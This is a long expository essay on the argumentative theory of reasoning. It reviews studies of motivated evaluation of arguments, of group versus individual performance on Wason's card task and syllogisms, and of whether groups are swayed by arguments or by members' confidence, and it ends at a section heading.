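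The ability also has limits. In another experiment, children up to age eight had trouble telling strong arguments from poor ones about whether to divide resources unequally. Even adults don't always spot circular reasoning. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate how well various fallacies justified their claims, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). Personal attacks averaged 1.71 and circular arguments 2.41. One reason may be that, as *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* explains, a circular argument looks sound at first because it is valid in form (any claim follows from itself).

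### Arguments people don't want to hear

Most of the evidence against the theory comes from politics and ethics, where people have opinions they care about. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) had 54 students rate short arguments for and against seven positions. One argument was that the death penalty should end because it risks executing innocent people. A computer timed the students' reading, and afterwards they listed the thoughts each conclusion brought to mind.

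Across this and a second experiment, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Edwards and Smith propose that an argument automatically calls related beliefs to mind and that, if it conflicts with them, the person then searches memory for material to undermine it. Unwelcome arguments prompted more attempts at refutation than welcome ones, which counts against the simpler explanation that people just remember more facts in favor of their own side. If that were the reason, both kinds of argument should prompt about the same number of thoughts.

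In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) found the same pattern with affirmative action and gun control. Their participants argued against the points they disliked and uncritically accepted the ones they liked. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they also favored sources on their own side.

Someone with good grounds for a belief can reasonably give arguments against it extra scrutiny, because those arguments are more likely than usual to contain a mistake. But people may also find fault where there is none, or miss real faults in arguments they like.

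Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three experiments in which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann compared how much people's ratings of an argument depend on its quality and on whether they agree with its claim. Participants rated arguments about political questions such as whether abortion should be legal. The good arguments offered relevant statistics or causes, and the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but agreement with the claim mattered about three times as much as quality. That ratio depends on the materials and would have been lower if the bad arguments had been worse or people's opinions milder.

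In the third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote two arguments for each topic. Both used essentially the same sentences for and against the claim, but in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics. Because the evidence was the same in both versions, it couldn't account for the difference. The open-science organization FORRT lists one successful replication of the effect of beliefs, by the same team.

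### Content and structure

In *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, the philosopher Maralee Harrell (2011) objects that Mercier and Sperber treat two different skills as one. Judging an argument's content means asking whether its premises are true, while judging its structure means asking whether they would support the conclusion if they were true. Someone who rejects an argument because she knows a premise is false has shown that she knows the facts, but she may still be unable to follow the argument's structure. In Harrell's own research, untrained college students could find the conclusion of a simple argument, but without prompting they were poor at identifying the premises and how those premises supported the conclusion.

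The distinction helps explain why the experiments disagree. The fruit problem is almost entirely about structure, since nobody has reason to doubt its premises about the store's apples. Political arguments depend heavily on content, and people often have to judge from memory whether a premise is true and what it leaves out. If what they remember favors their own side, their judgments will too. Good performance on logic problems is therefore weak evidence that people judge political arguments fairly.

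Experiments by Mercier and his colleagues support the theory most clearly for demonstrative arguments, those that prove their conclusion. Mercier (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments*, reports four experiments with Trouche and Shao in which people's confidence in their own answer did not affect how they judged an argument against it. Trust in the source sometimes did affect their judgment, unlike in the preliminary result that Mercier and Sperber described. Response times and results on later problems suggested that people considered a trusted source's argument more times, rather than holding it to a lower standard. It is still a hypothesis that the findings extend to arguments that are not conclusive.

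### Is harsh scrutiny compatible with fair judgment?

Mercier replies that people can judge an unwelcome argument fairly and still resist it. Suppose Sarah wants to rent an apartment in Soho, and Martin argues for Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. She may accept this as a point in favor of Brooklyn but find it too weak to change her mind, and then look for counterarguments to justify her refusal. If Martin can answer them, the discussion moves on. If he can't, for example because she is watching him on television, her unanswered counterarguments may leave her surer than before. The bias enters when she produces her reply, as in Mercier and Sperber's explanation of the death penalty studies. Mercier adds that sufficiently strong arguments tend to persuade people whatever their initial attitude, as they do on logic puzzles.

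The first part of this reply works for studies that measure only whether people change their minds. But Edwards and Smith asked participants to rate the argument itself, and so did Deans-Browne and Singmann. Mercier therefore has to say that people's counterarguments lowered those ratings. That may be true, but in the same article he lists it as an open question whether prior beliefs bias the first evaluation of an argument.

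An experiment to decide between the two accounts needs strong and weak arguments on both sides of an issue, and should measure how people rate each argument and how much their beliefs change. If Mercier is right, people may give lower ratings to all arguments they disagree with, but they should still distinguish strong from weak ones at least as well as they do on their own side. If evaluation itself is biased, the difference in effect between strong and weak arguments should be much smaller when the arguments oppose their views.

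This comparison isn't possible with much of the research. The arguments in Edwards and Smith's first experiment were all moderately strong. Marin and colleagues analyzed only fallacies, and the average rating was 2.63 for those that supported a participant's attitude and 1.98 for those that opposed it. The lower rating was more accurate because all the arguments were bad. Selective laziness predicts this result, but it doesn't show how people would have treated a good argument from the other side.

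Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, report a result that fits poorly with the theory. In one analysis, people were better at telling good arguments from bad when they believed the claim more strongly, which is the opposite of what selective laziness predicts. The finding depended on the statistical method, and Deans-Browne and Singmann take it as a reason to ask how best to measure belief bias.

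Counterarguments take time to find, so another test could ask participants to rate each argument immediately, or occupy their working memory with a second task while they read. If the bias against unwelcome arguments then shrinks but people still tell strong arguments from weak ones, the bias probably comes from the counterarguments, as Mercier says. If it stays the same when people have had no chance to think of a reply, the evaluation itself is biased.

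## How much better do groups do than individuals on logic puzzles?

According to the argumentative theory, when members of a group disagree but want the right answer, the group should usually adopt that answer once someone can prove it. Psychologists have tested this most often with Wason's card task. Groups do better on it than individuals, but the size of the advantage varies widely between experiments.

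### Twenty groups and four cards

The best-known result comes from *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), in which the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract version of the task to 143 college students. Of the 32 students who worked alone, three (9%) chose the right cards. The other 111 discussed the task in 20 groups of five or six, and 15 groups (75%) chose the right cards.

Ten of the groups discussed the puzzle from the start, and seven of them solved it. In the other ten, each member first chose cards alone, and eight of these groups solved it. Of the students who answered before talking, 21% were right. During the discussion, 35 students switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and two switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Conformity can't easily explain this, because most members began with a wrong answer. If they had merely followed the majority, more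 students would have abandoned the right answer than adopted it.

In three of the successful groups, nobody had started with the right answer. This can happen because a wrong selection can contain part of the right one. Suppose one member wants to turn E and 4, and another wants to turn all four cards. The first says that K is pointless. A third member asks what the 4 could show, and they drop that card too. The second member still wants to turn the 7 and explains why it matters. They are left with E and 7, a pair none of them had chosen.

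### Did the groups beat their best members?

Comparing 75% with 9% overstates the benefit of reasoning together, because a group of five has five chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle. A stricter test is whether the group does better than its best member would have done alone.

Psychologists call one possible pattern "truth wins": the group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it. Such a group fails only when all its members are wrong. If each member has probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, then all *n* members are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the group succeeds with probability

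1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Of the students who worked alone, 9.4% were right. At that rate, the chance that at least one member could solve the puzzle alone is 39% for a group of five (1 − 0.906⁵) and 45% for a group of six. In Moshman and Geil's study, 15 of 20 groups succeeded. If the true success rate were 45%, at least that many would succeed less than 1% of the time. On this baseline, discussion did much more than spread an answer that someone already had.

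If we use the 21% who were right before their group discussion, the formula gives 69% for groups of five and 76% for groups of six. The groups' actual 75% is about what "truth wins" predicts, so the percentages no longer show that groups beat their best members.

Choosing between the two baselines is hard. The 21% is the better figure for the ten groups whose members first answered privately, because it describes those same people, but the other ten groups gave no private answers. The 9% comes from only three correct answers, and if the true rate were 21%, a sample of 32 would contain three or fewer about 7% of the time. The two figures may well be estimates of the same ability. The better evidence that discussion can produce a new answer is that three groups succeeded although no member had been right beforehand. So at most seven of the ten groups with private answers included someone who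 was right, and eight succeeded.

A group can also follow a "majority wins" pattern, in which it adopts whatever answer most of its members already hold. The table compares the two patterns for a group of five, again assuming that members are right or wrong independently of each other.

| Chance that a member is right alone | Group is right if truth wins | Group is right if the majority wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
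| 9.4% | 39% | less than 1% |
| 21% | 69% | 7% |
| 71% | over 99% | 85% |

On a puzzle that most people get wrong, a group that decides by majority vote is less likely to be right than one person picked at random. Groups do well on the card task, so they can't simply be voting. But a lone member could persuade the others by being the most confident rather than by having the best argument.

### Comparing groups with the best of several individuals

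Researchers can avoid the formula by recruiting as many individuals as there are group members, having them work separately, and comparing the group with the best of them. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* reports such an experiment. Participants had to work out which digit each letter stood for by proposing sums and receiving the answers, both written in letters. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and fewer than pairs did. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

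Groups did less well when they had to discover a general rule from examples. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working independently. The groups were only as good as the second-best individual at finding correct rules, although they matched the best one at avoiding rules that the evidence had already contradicted. Demonstrability may explain the difference. A member can show that a proposed rule conflicts with an example, but she can't prove that her own rule is right while several others still fit.

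### Auctions and Japanese students

Groups seem to improve on the card task even when their members compete. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) compared ordinary discussion groups with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests could conflict. In these experiments, 9% of responses were correct when people worked alone and 50% when they worked in groups, according to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024). People learned the task as well in auctions as in groups, and both helped them with new reasoning problems afterwards.

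Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute these gains to pooled information and to feedback from what participants earned. The feedback has little to do with argument, since someone who loses money on a card has a reason to think again even if nobody explains the mistake. In *Teams Make You Smarter* (2010), Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues later recast the task as a market in assets. Teams of traders learned the solution faster than individual traders, and from less specific feedback, and some teams outperformed the best individuals. People who had traded in teams also did better alone on new versions of the task.

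Most of the early experiments took place in Western countries, but discussion also helped in Japan. Some psychologists had suspected that it would help less in societies where people avoid open disagreement. In a Japanese experiment that Massolo and colleagues cite, 20% of people solved the card task alone and 63% solved it in groups.

In *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan*, Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018) set out to fix some limitations of that experiment. Their participants solved an intellective task alone, then in a small group, then alone again, and once more after a delay. When at least one member had found the answer alone, the group agreed on it, as truth wins predicts. Most groups in which no member had found the answer alone also reached it, which Boku and colleagues contrast with results from Western countries. Members kept their gains when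 solving new problems alone. Mercier worked on both Japanese studies, so they aren't independent tests of his theory, but they count against the idea that the benefit depends on a Western taste for debate.

### Puzzles on which one right member is not enough

Groups have a much smaller advantage on syllogism problems, in which people decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. People working alone often accept conclusions they believe and reject ones they don't, regardless of the logic. Psychologists call this belief bias.

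In their first study, Massolo and colleagues gave eight syllogisms to 239 Argentinian students. About half worked alone, and the rest worked in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. On average, individuals judged 5.70 of the eight correctly and groups judged 6.07 correctly. Groups recognized 81% of the valid arguments, compared with 68% for individuals, but only 70% of the invalid ones, compared with 74% for individuals. Groups were more likely than individuals to accept both valid and invalid arguments, which by itself would explain some of their success with the valid ones. The small overall advantage is also less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the analysis treated the 120 people in groups as if each had answered independently.

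Groups did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. One such argument has the premises that no writers are actresses and that some actresses are famous women, and concludes that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who did not act. To see this, someone has to imagine that the conclusion is false, even though everyone believes it. Massolo and colleagues suggest that people try to find a way to make a believable conclusion fit the premises, and a group has more people trying. Nobody in the group has a motive to object either, which, on the argumentative theory, removes the main advantage of discussion.

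Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, asked which pattern best describes such groups. In their first study, 115 students judged the same kind of factual syllogisms and were right 71% of the time alone and 78% in groups. These appear to be the same students as in the second study of the 2024 paper, so the two results should count only once. In a second study, 111 students judged syllogisms about abortion and were right 67% of the time alone and 77% in groups. Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" best fits the factual arguments, and that "majority rule", in which a group needs two-thirds of its members to agree at the start, best fits the arguments about abortion. They speculate that on a divisive subject, members try to win others over to their politics instead of explaining the logic.

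The figures don't support either half of that conclusion very well. In the first study, the "truth wins" rule described 79% of the group answers, only slightly more than the 77% for a rule that requires two correct members. When just one member was right beforehand, the group adopted the correct answer only 27% of the time. If the "truth wins" rule had held, almost every group would have answered correctly, because nearly every group had at least one member who was right.

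In the second study, when only one member was right, the group adopted that member's answer in 7 of 17 cases (41%), more often than in the first study. Massolo and Traversi report that the truth-wins model fit only 21% of the correct group answers about abortion. Yet 148 of the 153 correct answers came from groups that included a member who was right, and in the first study they had counted such answers as fitting the model. They therefore seem to have applied the model differently in the two studies, so the contrast between the results is weak evidence that politics changes how groups decide. The sample was also poorly suited to the question because 92% of the students were on the same side.

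Groups often get this puzzle wrong even when a member has the right answer, partly because there are only two possible answers. If five people guess, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right, but a lucky guesser can't prove the answer to the others. Lucky guesses are less likely in the card task, because its four cards allow 16 different selections.

### Five hundred online chats

Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) assembled *DeliData*, the largest collection of group discussions of the card task, to study how people deliberate. It contains 500 conversations among groups of two to five people, averaging about three. Most participants were crowd workers who earned $2 for taking part and another $1 for a correct answer. Each person chose cards alone, joined a text chat, and then chose again. The instructions suggested talking for five to seven minutes, but nobody enforced the limits,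 and group members did not have to agree.

In one of the conversations, a member starts by asking the others what they chose. Two of them give the same common wrong answer. Someone then suggests considering a different selection, and the group eventually settles on the correct one.

Few of the chats went that well. Across all 500, the share of people with the right answer rose from 11% before chatting to 33% afterward. The gain was larger in a pilot with 53 volunteers from a university psychology department, where the share rose from 19% to 57%.

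| Experiment | Right alone | Right in or after discussion | What the second figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% | Groups |
| Japanese experiment cited by Massolo and colleagues | 20% | 63% | Answers given in groups |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% | Answers given in groups |
| DeliData, university volunteers | 19% | 57% | Individual members after the chat |
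| DeliData, online workers | 11% | 32% | Individual members after the chat |

Karadzhov and colleagues also report that 64% of the groups improved. They gave partial credit, a quarter of a point for each card that a person correctly turned or left alone. Someone who starts with E and 4 and then drops the 4 gains a quarter of a point without solving the puzzle. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of the groups as a benchmark for simulations with AI models. When only the exact answer counted, 41% of the groups improved, 4% got worse and the rest stayed the same.

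By the same scoring, 24% of the groups ended with all members choosing the same cards. Members agreed on the right cards in 11% of all groups and on wrong ones in 13%, so agreement did not show that a group had found the answer.

But this measure overstates how often groups disagreed. About a fifth of the participants never wrote a message, and the scoring uses a silent member's last recorded choice, which may be the one they made before the chat. One such choice can make a group that agreed count as split. When Shao counted only people who had posted, the share of groups in full agreement rose from 24% to 57%. It was 52% when he used the answers people submitted, and 51% in the 45 groups in which everyone had posted. The 11% is therefore best read as a minimum.

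### Why did the online groups do so much worse?

Moshman and Geil's 75% is higher than these results partly because it measures something different. It is the share of groups that got the answer, whereas the 11% is the share of groups in which every member ended up with it, including those who took no part. The 33% of individuals who were right after the chat is a fairer comparison, though it is still less than half of 75%.

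Group size and starting ability could account for most of the remaining gap. If each member has an 11% chance of being right, then under truth wins, 30% of groups of three and 37% of groups of four would succeed. If every successful group convinced all its members, the same percentages of individuals would be right afterwards. The actual figure was 33%. Moshman and Geil's groups were nearly twice as large, and the students who answered privately were nearly twice as likely to be right. Given those differences, a large gap would appear even if both sets of groups were equally good at recognizing a correct argument.

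The online groups' conversations don't fit the truth-wins model, however. When exactly one member started with the right answer, that person convinced at least one other member only 35% of the time. But of the groups in which somebody was right at the end, 44% had started with nobody right. These two departures from the model roughly cancel out. Some of the new right answers may not have come from argument. A few people would have found the solution just by looking at the cards again, and DeliData has no comparison group of people who reconsidered alone.

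The low success rate of members who alone had the right answer is the more serious problem for the argumentative theory, because that is when a good argument should persuade the others. But the conditions may have made persuasion difficult. By Laughlin and Ellis's definition, as Trouche and colleagues quote it, a member with the right answer also needs enough time to demonstrate it. The average DeliData chat had 28 messages of eight or nine words each, or about 240 words for the whole group, including greetings. A member who doesn't have to agree with anyone can also keep her answer and collect her $2. And a member who never posts can't explain a correct answer or say why she doesn't accept someone else's.

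The university volunteers wrote longer chats than the crowd workers, averaging about 39 messages, and more of them got the right answer. Karadzhov and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were more dedicated, but they also started from a higher level, and there were only 18 groups. The crowd workers' figures leave out 160 conversations that were too short, of poor quality or had too few active members, so an unselected sample would probably do worse.

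Extra time alone might not have helped much. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) analyzed the same conversations in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* and found that the length of a chat was only weakly related to how much the group improved (a correlation of 0.10). The number of different solutions that members mentioned was a better predictor (0.28). Groups of three or more improved more than pairs, but this seems to be because larger groups start with a greater variety of answers. Once the analysis took that variety into account, group size did not help predict improvement.

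Variety in initial answers also predicted improvement in groups where nobody began with the right answer, as we would expect from the argumentative theory. The evidence is correlational, though, and groups with varied answers may differ in other ways. For example, they may include more people who had thought about the problem instead of picking the cards that the rule mentions.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to groups of three or six, have them talk either face to face or by text, and require only some of the groups to agree. Until then, the 75% figure is best treated as what groups of five or six students can achieve in a good discussion. It may be much too high for a short chat among three strangers.

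### What people expect from groups

Most people expect discussion to help less than it does. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (2015), Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report six studies in which participants solved the card task and then estimated how well people do on it alone and in groups. Participants underestimated the improvement in every sample, including those of Americans, Indians, Japanese people, European managers and psychologists who study reasoning.

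People still underestimated the benefit of discussion after the researchers had explained the correct answer, so not knowing the solution can't be the whole explanation. Even those who had just solved the problem in a group made the same mistake. Mercier and colleagues worry that such low expectations keep people from making good use of work teams, collaborative learning and deliberative assemblies. How much this mistake matters will depend on the kind of group. An estimate that only a third of people would get the answer after discussing it would have been far too low for Moshman and Geil's students, but almost exactly right for the groups in DeliData.

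## Do groups improve because of arguments or because they follow confident members?

Suppose one member of a group solves the card task and the others adopt her answer. She may have shown them why the card with the 7 matters, or they may only have noticed how sure she was. If people who are right tend to be more confident, groups would improve either way. But the argumentative theory requires that arguments cause most of the improvement, because it assumes that listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones.

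The confidence heuristic means giving more weight to an opinion because its holder seems sure, and it is often sensible. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) imagine two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. If people usually sound surer when they know more, and both friends want a good meal, Ben does well to follow Ava's confident suggestion even if she never mentions her sister.

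In 2014, Trouche and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. Both allow that people with the right answer are more confident on average, so the researchers looked for points on which the predictions differ:

- If arguments do the work, a good one should change minds even when nothing indicates how confident its author was.
- If confidence does the work, the most confident people should be the hardest to persuade.
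- When the member with the right answer is not the most confident, the group should adopt her answer if arguments decide, and the most confident member's answer if confidence does.
- People who have understood an argument should sometimes be able to solve a new problem of the same kind alone. People who merely deferred to someone have no reason to improve.

### A single printed argument

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris tried the bat and ball problem and two similar ones, and read a printed argument after each answer. The arguments came from earlier participants, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Students who were wrong read an argument for the right answer on 40 occasions and switched to it on 18 of them (45%). Students who were right read an argument for the usual wrong answer on 35 occasions, and none of them switched.

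In the second experiment, 215 people online answered the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick, rated their confidence in their answer and the quality of their reason for it, and then read one argument against their answer. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of those could then justify the right answer themselves. None of the 19 who had been right changed their minds.

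More confident people were no less likely to give up the wrong answer. Among the 166, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. People who thought highly of their own reason were more likely to abandon it (46% against 30%). Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument gave some people a sudden insight, so they accepted it before looking for counterarguments. They add that the finding needs replication.

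The researchers tested whether the argument had persuaded people merely by sounding clever. They gave the same arguments to people who had answered an altered question, whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The argument for "yes" is not valid for that question, and only one of the 26 people who had correctly chosen "cannot be determined" gave up that answer. The researchers might also have picked unusually good arguments for the right answer, so in another control experiment they drew five at random for each side. In that experiment, 41 of 83 people with the wrong answer changed their minds, and none of the 20 with the right answer did.

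These experiments show that an argument can persuade people without help from its author's confidence. They don't show how much confidence would have added, because they didn't compare hesitant and confident versions of the same argument. At least half of the people who had a wrong answer kept it after reading a correct argument against it.

### Twenty-two Swiss groups

Confidence could have more influence in face-to-face discussion, where people can hear it in a speaker's voice. In the third experiment, Swiss students solved the Linda problem alone, rated their confidence, and then discussed the problem in groups of three to five until they agreed. Of the 87 students analyzed, in 22 groups, 19 (22%) were right when working alone, and 55 (63%) were in groups that gave the right answer after discussion.

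In 11 groups, at least one member had the right answer beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of them, one member persuaded peers who all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer even though all their members had started with "cannot be determined".

Students with the right answer were somewhat more confident on average (74% against 63%), so in most groups both explanations predict the same outcome. But in four of the 11 groups, the member who was right was not the most confident, and all four groups still chose the right answer. If each side had an even chance of winning, that would happen one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not decisive. The ratings were also private, so a student who reported low confidence may still have sounded sure when she spoke.

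The researchers formed 25 groups and left out three. One was the group that had objected to the labels "married" and "not married". If that group counts as a failure, 11 of 12 groups adopted the right answer. The other two each included a student who had answered "yes" without a valid justification. Excluding these two makes sense for testing whether proofs persuade people, but such groups could have shown whether people will follow a right answer that nobody can defend.

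### Did the members understand the answer?

Afterwards the students worked on two new problems alone. In the first, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one. The students had to say whether someone without a dog lives just below someone with a dog. The answer is yes, whether or not the person on the third floor has one. The other problem looks similar, but its answer is "cannot be determined", so a student who had learned only that the surprising answer is "yes" would get it wrong.

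Psychologists call success on such problems transfer. Here it means solving a new problem with the same structure alone, after discussing the first one. Thirty-four of the 87 students (39%) solved both problems, compared with the 22% who had solved the original. Thirty-one of the 34 came from groups that had found the right answer. Only three came from the 32 students in unsuccessful groups, who had also spent time on the puzzle, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

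These figures show that at least a third of the people who changed to the right answer could apply the reasoning to a new case, but they don't show that most of them understood it. The successful groups had 55 members, 19 of whom had solved the original problem before the discussion. Even if all 19 also solved the new problems, 12 of the other 36 members did too. The rest may have followed the proof and forgotten it, or gone along with the group.

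The experiment also had no comparison group of students who went over the problem again alone. *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* reports a randomized comparison of that kind, in which students either discussed their answers with a classmate or explained them to themselves. Students who had been wrong were more likely to switch to the right answer after talking to a classmate who was right than after explaining their answer to themselves. Talking to a classmate who was also wrong worked about as well as self-explanation.

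### Ten-year-olds and the stamp collector

Children might rely on confidence more than adults do, because they find it harder to put reasons into words. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, confident children persuaded their classmates of wrong answers to a physics problem. Trouche and colleagues therefore gave three arithmetic puzzles to 151 French children with an average age of almost 11. The children worked alone first. Groups of four or five then discussed two of the puzzles, and an experimenter explained the third to the class.

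| Puzzle (one of two versions) | Right answer | Usual wrong answer | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups that adopted the right answer when a member had it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three birds circle a mountain in 30 minutes. How long do four birds take? | 30 | 40 | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| A book is 33rd from the left on a shelf and 44th from the right. How many books are there? | 76 | 77 | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
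| A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much does he make? | 20 | 10 | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

On the first two puzzles, the children behaved like the Swiss students. Groups chose the right answer in 11 of the 12 discussions in which a child who was right was not the most confident member. On the stamp puzzle, they did so in only four of seven such discussions. Johnson and Torcivia found something similar in 1967 with pairs of adults and the horse version of the puzzle.

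The stamp puzzle is the easiest of the three to solve alone, so difficulty can't be the reason. A child can get 20 by adding and subtracting the amounts in turn, but may not be able to say why it is wrong to subtract €10 for the repurchase. In an experiment by Sander and Mathieu, 46% of students gave the usual wrong answer, compared with 12% when the trades involved two different objects, which removes the apparent loss. So to convince the others, a child may also have to explain why the tempting answer is wrong, as in Macchi and Bagassi's experiments.

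The children also tried new versions of the puzzles alone. After the experimenter's explanation, 55% to 57% solved each puzzle, compared with 23% to 39% after discussion. The gap comes mostly from groups in which no child had the right answer. In groups where at least one child had found it, 44% to 63% of the children succeeded, which was not reliably different from the rate after the explanation. This comparison somewhat favors discussion because it excludes the groups in which nobody had solved the puzzle.

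### How far does the result reach?

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments had the best chance of outweighing confidence. They point out that if confidence had dominated even there, it would probably dominate on less clear-cut problems too, but that the success of arguments on the chosen problems doesn't mean they would also succeed on less clear-cut ones. Their experiments show that people can judge an argument on its content, but not how often they do so outside such puzzles.

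The finding that nobody abandoned a right answer is also based on few people. Across the three experiments with the original Linda problem, 44 people had the right answer and read an argument against it. If the true rate of abandoning it were nearly 7%, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 44 would do so. The arguments for the wrong answers came from ordinary participants who had made the mistake themselves, not from a skilled advocate trying to mislead.

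Levin and Druyan's result raises a harder problem. The physics question required 13-year-olds to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, which they had presumably never studied. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments on its side, so that arguments decided the outcome even there. That could be true, but if we credit every success to good arguments and every failure to plausible bad ones, no result could count against the explanation. Researchers could test it by printing the children's arguments and measuring how well they persuade other children without the speakers present.

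### Evidence that confidence matters

Confidence had more influence in an experiment reported in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making* (Zarnoth and Sniezek, 1997). Pairs solved easy mathematical problems, which have provable answers. According to Trouche and colleagues, when the more confident member was right, all 24 pairs adopted that member's answer. When the more confident member was wrong, seven of 12 pairs still did. Seven pairs is a small number, and in some of them the less confident member may also have been wrong, so there was no good argument to ignore. But the wider analysis found that confidence had an effect beyond its link with being right.

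*Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* (Aramovich and Larson, 2013) found that members who were right were more likely to demonstrate the solution when they were in the minority, presumably because a majority has less need to. But a member who was the only one with the right answer tended to keep it to themselves if they were unsure of it. Whether a group hears an argument at all can therefore depend on confidence, even if what happens next depends on the argument. This might help explain why, in the DeliData chats, members who were the only ones with the right answer so often failed to persuade anyone.

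Some of those unsure members may have guessed the correct answer by luck. When they failed to persuade anyone, the group would seem to have followed confidence rather than the truth. Trouche and colleagues guarded against lucky guesses by using open-ended questions or requiring a justification, which may partly explain why the studies disagree.

Pulford and colleagues expected confidence to matter most on judgmental tasks, where arguments are hard to put into words. In their first experiment, pairs tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One member had a computer-made portrait that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a poor likeness. People with the poor likeness chose the suspect in 7% of trials in a pilot study without discussion, and in 60% after talking to a better-informed partner. With simple shapes instead of faces, the better-informed member persuaded the other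 in about 85% of trials, and instant messages worked about as well as talking in person.

These experiments show that people who know more are more confident and more persuasive, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of confidence. The member with the better portrait also had better things to say, and many participants described ears, hair and eyebrows in detail. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of such research, notes that discussion lets people assess the evidence behind an opinion, and that a well-argued opinion generally sways them more than one merely stated with confidence.

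### When confidence is all that members can share

Confidence-weighted voting gives more weight to the votes of more confident people. If a voter believes they have a probability *c* of being right, their vote has a weight of log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and the side with the larger total wins. This is the best possible rule when people judge independently and their confidence is accurate.

Adding these weights is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose one juror is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent, or odds of 3.2 to 1, and two others are each 51% sure that the suspect is guilty. The two jurors' combined odds for guilt are only 1.08 to 1, so the confident juror outweighs them. If each of the two were 65% sure, their combined odds would be 3.4 to 1 and guilt would narrowly win.

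Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, compared this rule with seven real groups of three students. Each student watched a different rapid series of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair coin or a biased one had produced it. The discs went by too fast for calculation, so the students could share little except how clear the evidence had felt. After discussion, the groups were right in 76.2% of trials, exactly as often as confidence-weighted voting would have been, compared with 66.7% for a simple majority vote. The real groups gave confident members somewhat less extra weight than the formula does, but they evidently used confidence well when they had little else to share.

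The same rule would have failed on the Linda problem. At the Swiss students' average confidence, one member with the right answer has odds of 2.8 to 1, while three who share the wrong answer have combined odds of 5.2 to 1. The calculation is rough because the students chose verbal descriptions of their confidence instead of giving probabilities, but it makes weighted voting an unlikely explanation for the five groups in which one person persuaded everyone else.

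### When most people are wrong

Following the more confident member is riskier on questions that mislead most people. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who had answered separately and took the more confident member's answer. When they judged which of two irregular lines was longer, this rule was right 85% of the time for lines that most people judged correctly, compared with 82% for the better member. For lines that most people misjudged, it was right only 17% of the time, worse than either member (25% and 26%).

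Koriat's explanation is that people feel sure when the clues that come to mind agree with each other. Because people draw on similar clues, they tend to be more confident in answers that more people would give. Those answers are usually right, but not always. If two people disagree about whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) tested whether discussion makes pairs more accurate. Forty pairs judged lines and another 40 answered geography questions, such as whether Lima is west of Miami (it isn't). Discussion made the pairs more accurate on questions that most individuals got right and less accurate on those that most got wrong, with no reliable gain overall. When pairs settled on the wrong answer about lines that misled most individuals, their members' average confidence rose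 from 72% to 80%.

But the more confident member prevailed in only 58% of disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography, so the pairs were not simply deferring to confidence. Discussion also raised and lowered accuracy more than always following the more confident member would have. Arguments therefore probably had an effect, but on the misleading questions the plausible arguments favored the wrong answer. One participant argued that a line was longer because it had more segments, and nobody could disprove this without a way to measure the lines.

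### Between proof and guesswork

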